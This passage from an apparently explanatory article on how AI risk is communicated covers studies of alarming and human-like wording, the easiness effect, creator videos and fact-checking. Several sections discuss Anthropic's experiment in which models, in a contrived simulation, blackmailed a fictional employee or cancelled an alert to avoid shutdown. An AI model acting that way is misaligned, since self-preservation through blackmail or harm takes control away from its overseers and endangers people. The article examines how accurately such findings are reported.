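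| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.52 | −0.55 | −0.14 |

Human-like wording made a negligible difference of about 0.03 points on each question. The data favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other.

The alarming articles had a much larger effect. The 97 people who read them came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and lost confidence in safety testing, while readers of the neutral articles moved slightly the other way. The two groups differed by about half a point on both questions.

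Agreement with statements about losing control of AI fell in every group, including the one that had just read about catastrophe. On this subject, the researchers asked different questions before and after, and people were less willing to agree with the later ones because they made stronger claims, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell least among those who had read the alarming articles, so the articles may well have increased worry about losing control. The researchers compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, and found the result inconclusive.

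One of the three alarming articles was Anthropic's report on the blackmail experiment. The researchers used excerpts and didn't edit the language. We can't separate its effect from that of the other two, a *New York Times* story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google and an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety. But together the three articles changed people's views, and none had a title about murder. Exaggeration may help more with getting people to click than with persuading them afterwards.

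The study covers one reading session, and the researchers accept that years of hearing about what AI "wants" could have an effect that half an hour doesn't. The human-like wording it tested was also mild. Changing "processes" to "thinks" barely alters what a reader expects to happen, but "tried to murder an employee" describes a different event from "cancelled an alert in a simulation". Careful creators should probably worry less about verbs like "think" and more about words that change the facts.

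### Simple texts and overconfident readers

Even an accurate simplification can make people too confident in their own judgement, apparently because a text that is easy to follow makes the underlying question feel easy too. Psychologists call this the easiness effect. In an experiment published in 2017, Lisa Scharrer and colleagues gave laypeople real articles about science, some written for the public and some for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgement of them than after reading the expert ones.

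AI explainers are designed to be easy to follow, so they may well have the same effect. Someone who has watched a clear 12-minute video on how training works may feel able to judge whether researchers can control a superintelligent system, even though people who have spent their careers on that question still disagree. The effect should help people who dismiss the risk just as much, since a simple clip saying that chatbots only predict the next word could leave viewers equally sure that there is nothing to fear.

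Campaigners might not mind if an easy explanation leaves viewers agreeing with them and feeling confident about it. But an equally easy explanation of the opposite view could presumably undo that agreement. Very few viewers would choose to read the expert articles that people in the experiment were asked to read, so it is more practical for short videos to say which parts of the argument are simple and which are disputed. A video about the blackmail experiment could explain simply what the models did and add that the implications for real systems are disputed.

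### A correction with 6 million views

Creators can be accurate and still reach a large audience. In July 2026, the science communicator Avisha NessAiver made a TikTok correcting false claims about how much water data centres use. It was NessAiver's most popular video from the Plz Don't Kill Us programme, and Transformer reports that it got more than 6 million views and over 800,000 likes. Andy Masley's influential long essay debunking the same claims had 452 likes on Substack.

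The comparison with Masley shows that a careful argument can reach a mass audience once somebody turns it into a good video. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because liking a TikTok takes less effort than reading a very long essay, and Substack has far fewer users. NessAiver's video also told the many people who dislike data centres that one of their reasons is wrong, which would not seem likely to make it popular.

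This is unlikely to happen often. The programme may have produced as many as 1,800 videos that month, and most fellows never had a hit. NessAiver also started with more skill than most of the other fellows. Correcting a myth also has an advantage over most accurate content, because it lets viewers feel that they know something other people have got wrong. An accurate video saying that experts disagree about extinction and that the evidence is hard to interpret is less satisfying.

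Spartz's video took off after he made the title more dramatic, and NessAiver's took off while correcting a mistake. Neither creator tested the alternative, so we don't know how many views Spartz would have lost with an accurate title, or how many more NessAiver could have gained by exaggerating. We can say only that an accurate video can still reach a huge audience.

Funders have little way to reward accuracy. A video that conveys an exaggerated claim very clearly could still get a high fidelity score in Chen and Abramovitch's formula.

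### How creators check their work

Before publishing, AI in Context gets comments on its scripts from colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers, and any necessary sign-offs from the advisers. This should catch wrong numbers and muddled explanations. It is less likely to catch missing caveats, because reviewers who know the *AI 2027* scenario well already know how speculative it is and may not notice that the script doesn't say so. A reviewer who has never heard of the scenario, or who thinks it's nonsense, would be more useful for that.

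Plz Don't Kill Us had so many people posting every day that its organisers could hardly have had an expert approve each script, so it relied instead on its rule against "neglectfully misinformed" videos. That rule seems aimed at carelessness, but someone could check every fact in a video and still leave out the most important one.

Spartz published an unusually thorough source list for the "murder" video. It gives a timestamp and a source link for each of 25 statements, usually with a note on what the source covers and sometimes with page numbers. Anyone who doubts that a model resorted to blackmail 96% of the time can find the figure in a few minutes.

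Such a list also makes mistakes easier to find. Spartz says in the video that the "godfathers of AI" (Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio) have endorsed the experiment's results. *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown* has no entry for that statement. It lists clips of both men warning about self-preservation, but dates them to 2024, the year before Anthropic published the experiment. Hinton and Bengio may have endorsed the results later, but these clips can't be evidence that they did. The list also cites a *Newsweek* article, rather than Anthropic's report, for the claim that a model literally tried to murder someone.

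A source list can't make up for a video's failure to mention an experiment's conditions. Viewers would have to open Anthropic's report to learn how contrived the scenario was, and they have no particular reason to if the video has told them the prompts were neutral. Spartz doesn't appear to have published how many people opened the list, but very likely only a tiny fraction of 10 million did. The list probably does more good by making the creator look everything up and by helping journalists and critics check the claims afterwards.

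Corrections have a similar problem with reach, because feeds rank each video separately and won't necessarily show a correction to everyone who saw the original. NessAiver followed the data centre video with another that added nuance, so the popular version had evidently left something out. Transformer doesn't report how many people watched the second one. Putting a correction in the caption or a pinned comment at least keeps it with the original video.

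Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these methods gives viewers of AI risk videos a more accurate understanding. The nearest evidence is that the fact-checked videos in Chmel and colleagues' experiment still shifted viewers' political views, so fact-checking evidently doesn't stop a video from being persuasive. But the researchers didn't compare these videos with unchecked ones, or ask how accurately viewers understood the issues.

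Spartz's video would suit a proper test. Researchers could show some people the original and others a version with one extra sentence, saying that the employee was fictional and that the scenario left the models few other options. They could ask both groups what happened in the AI experiment and how worried they are about AI. If the extra sentence made people much less worried, much of the original's effect came from a misunderstanding. If it made little difference, creators would have no good reason to leave it out.
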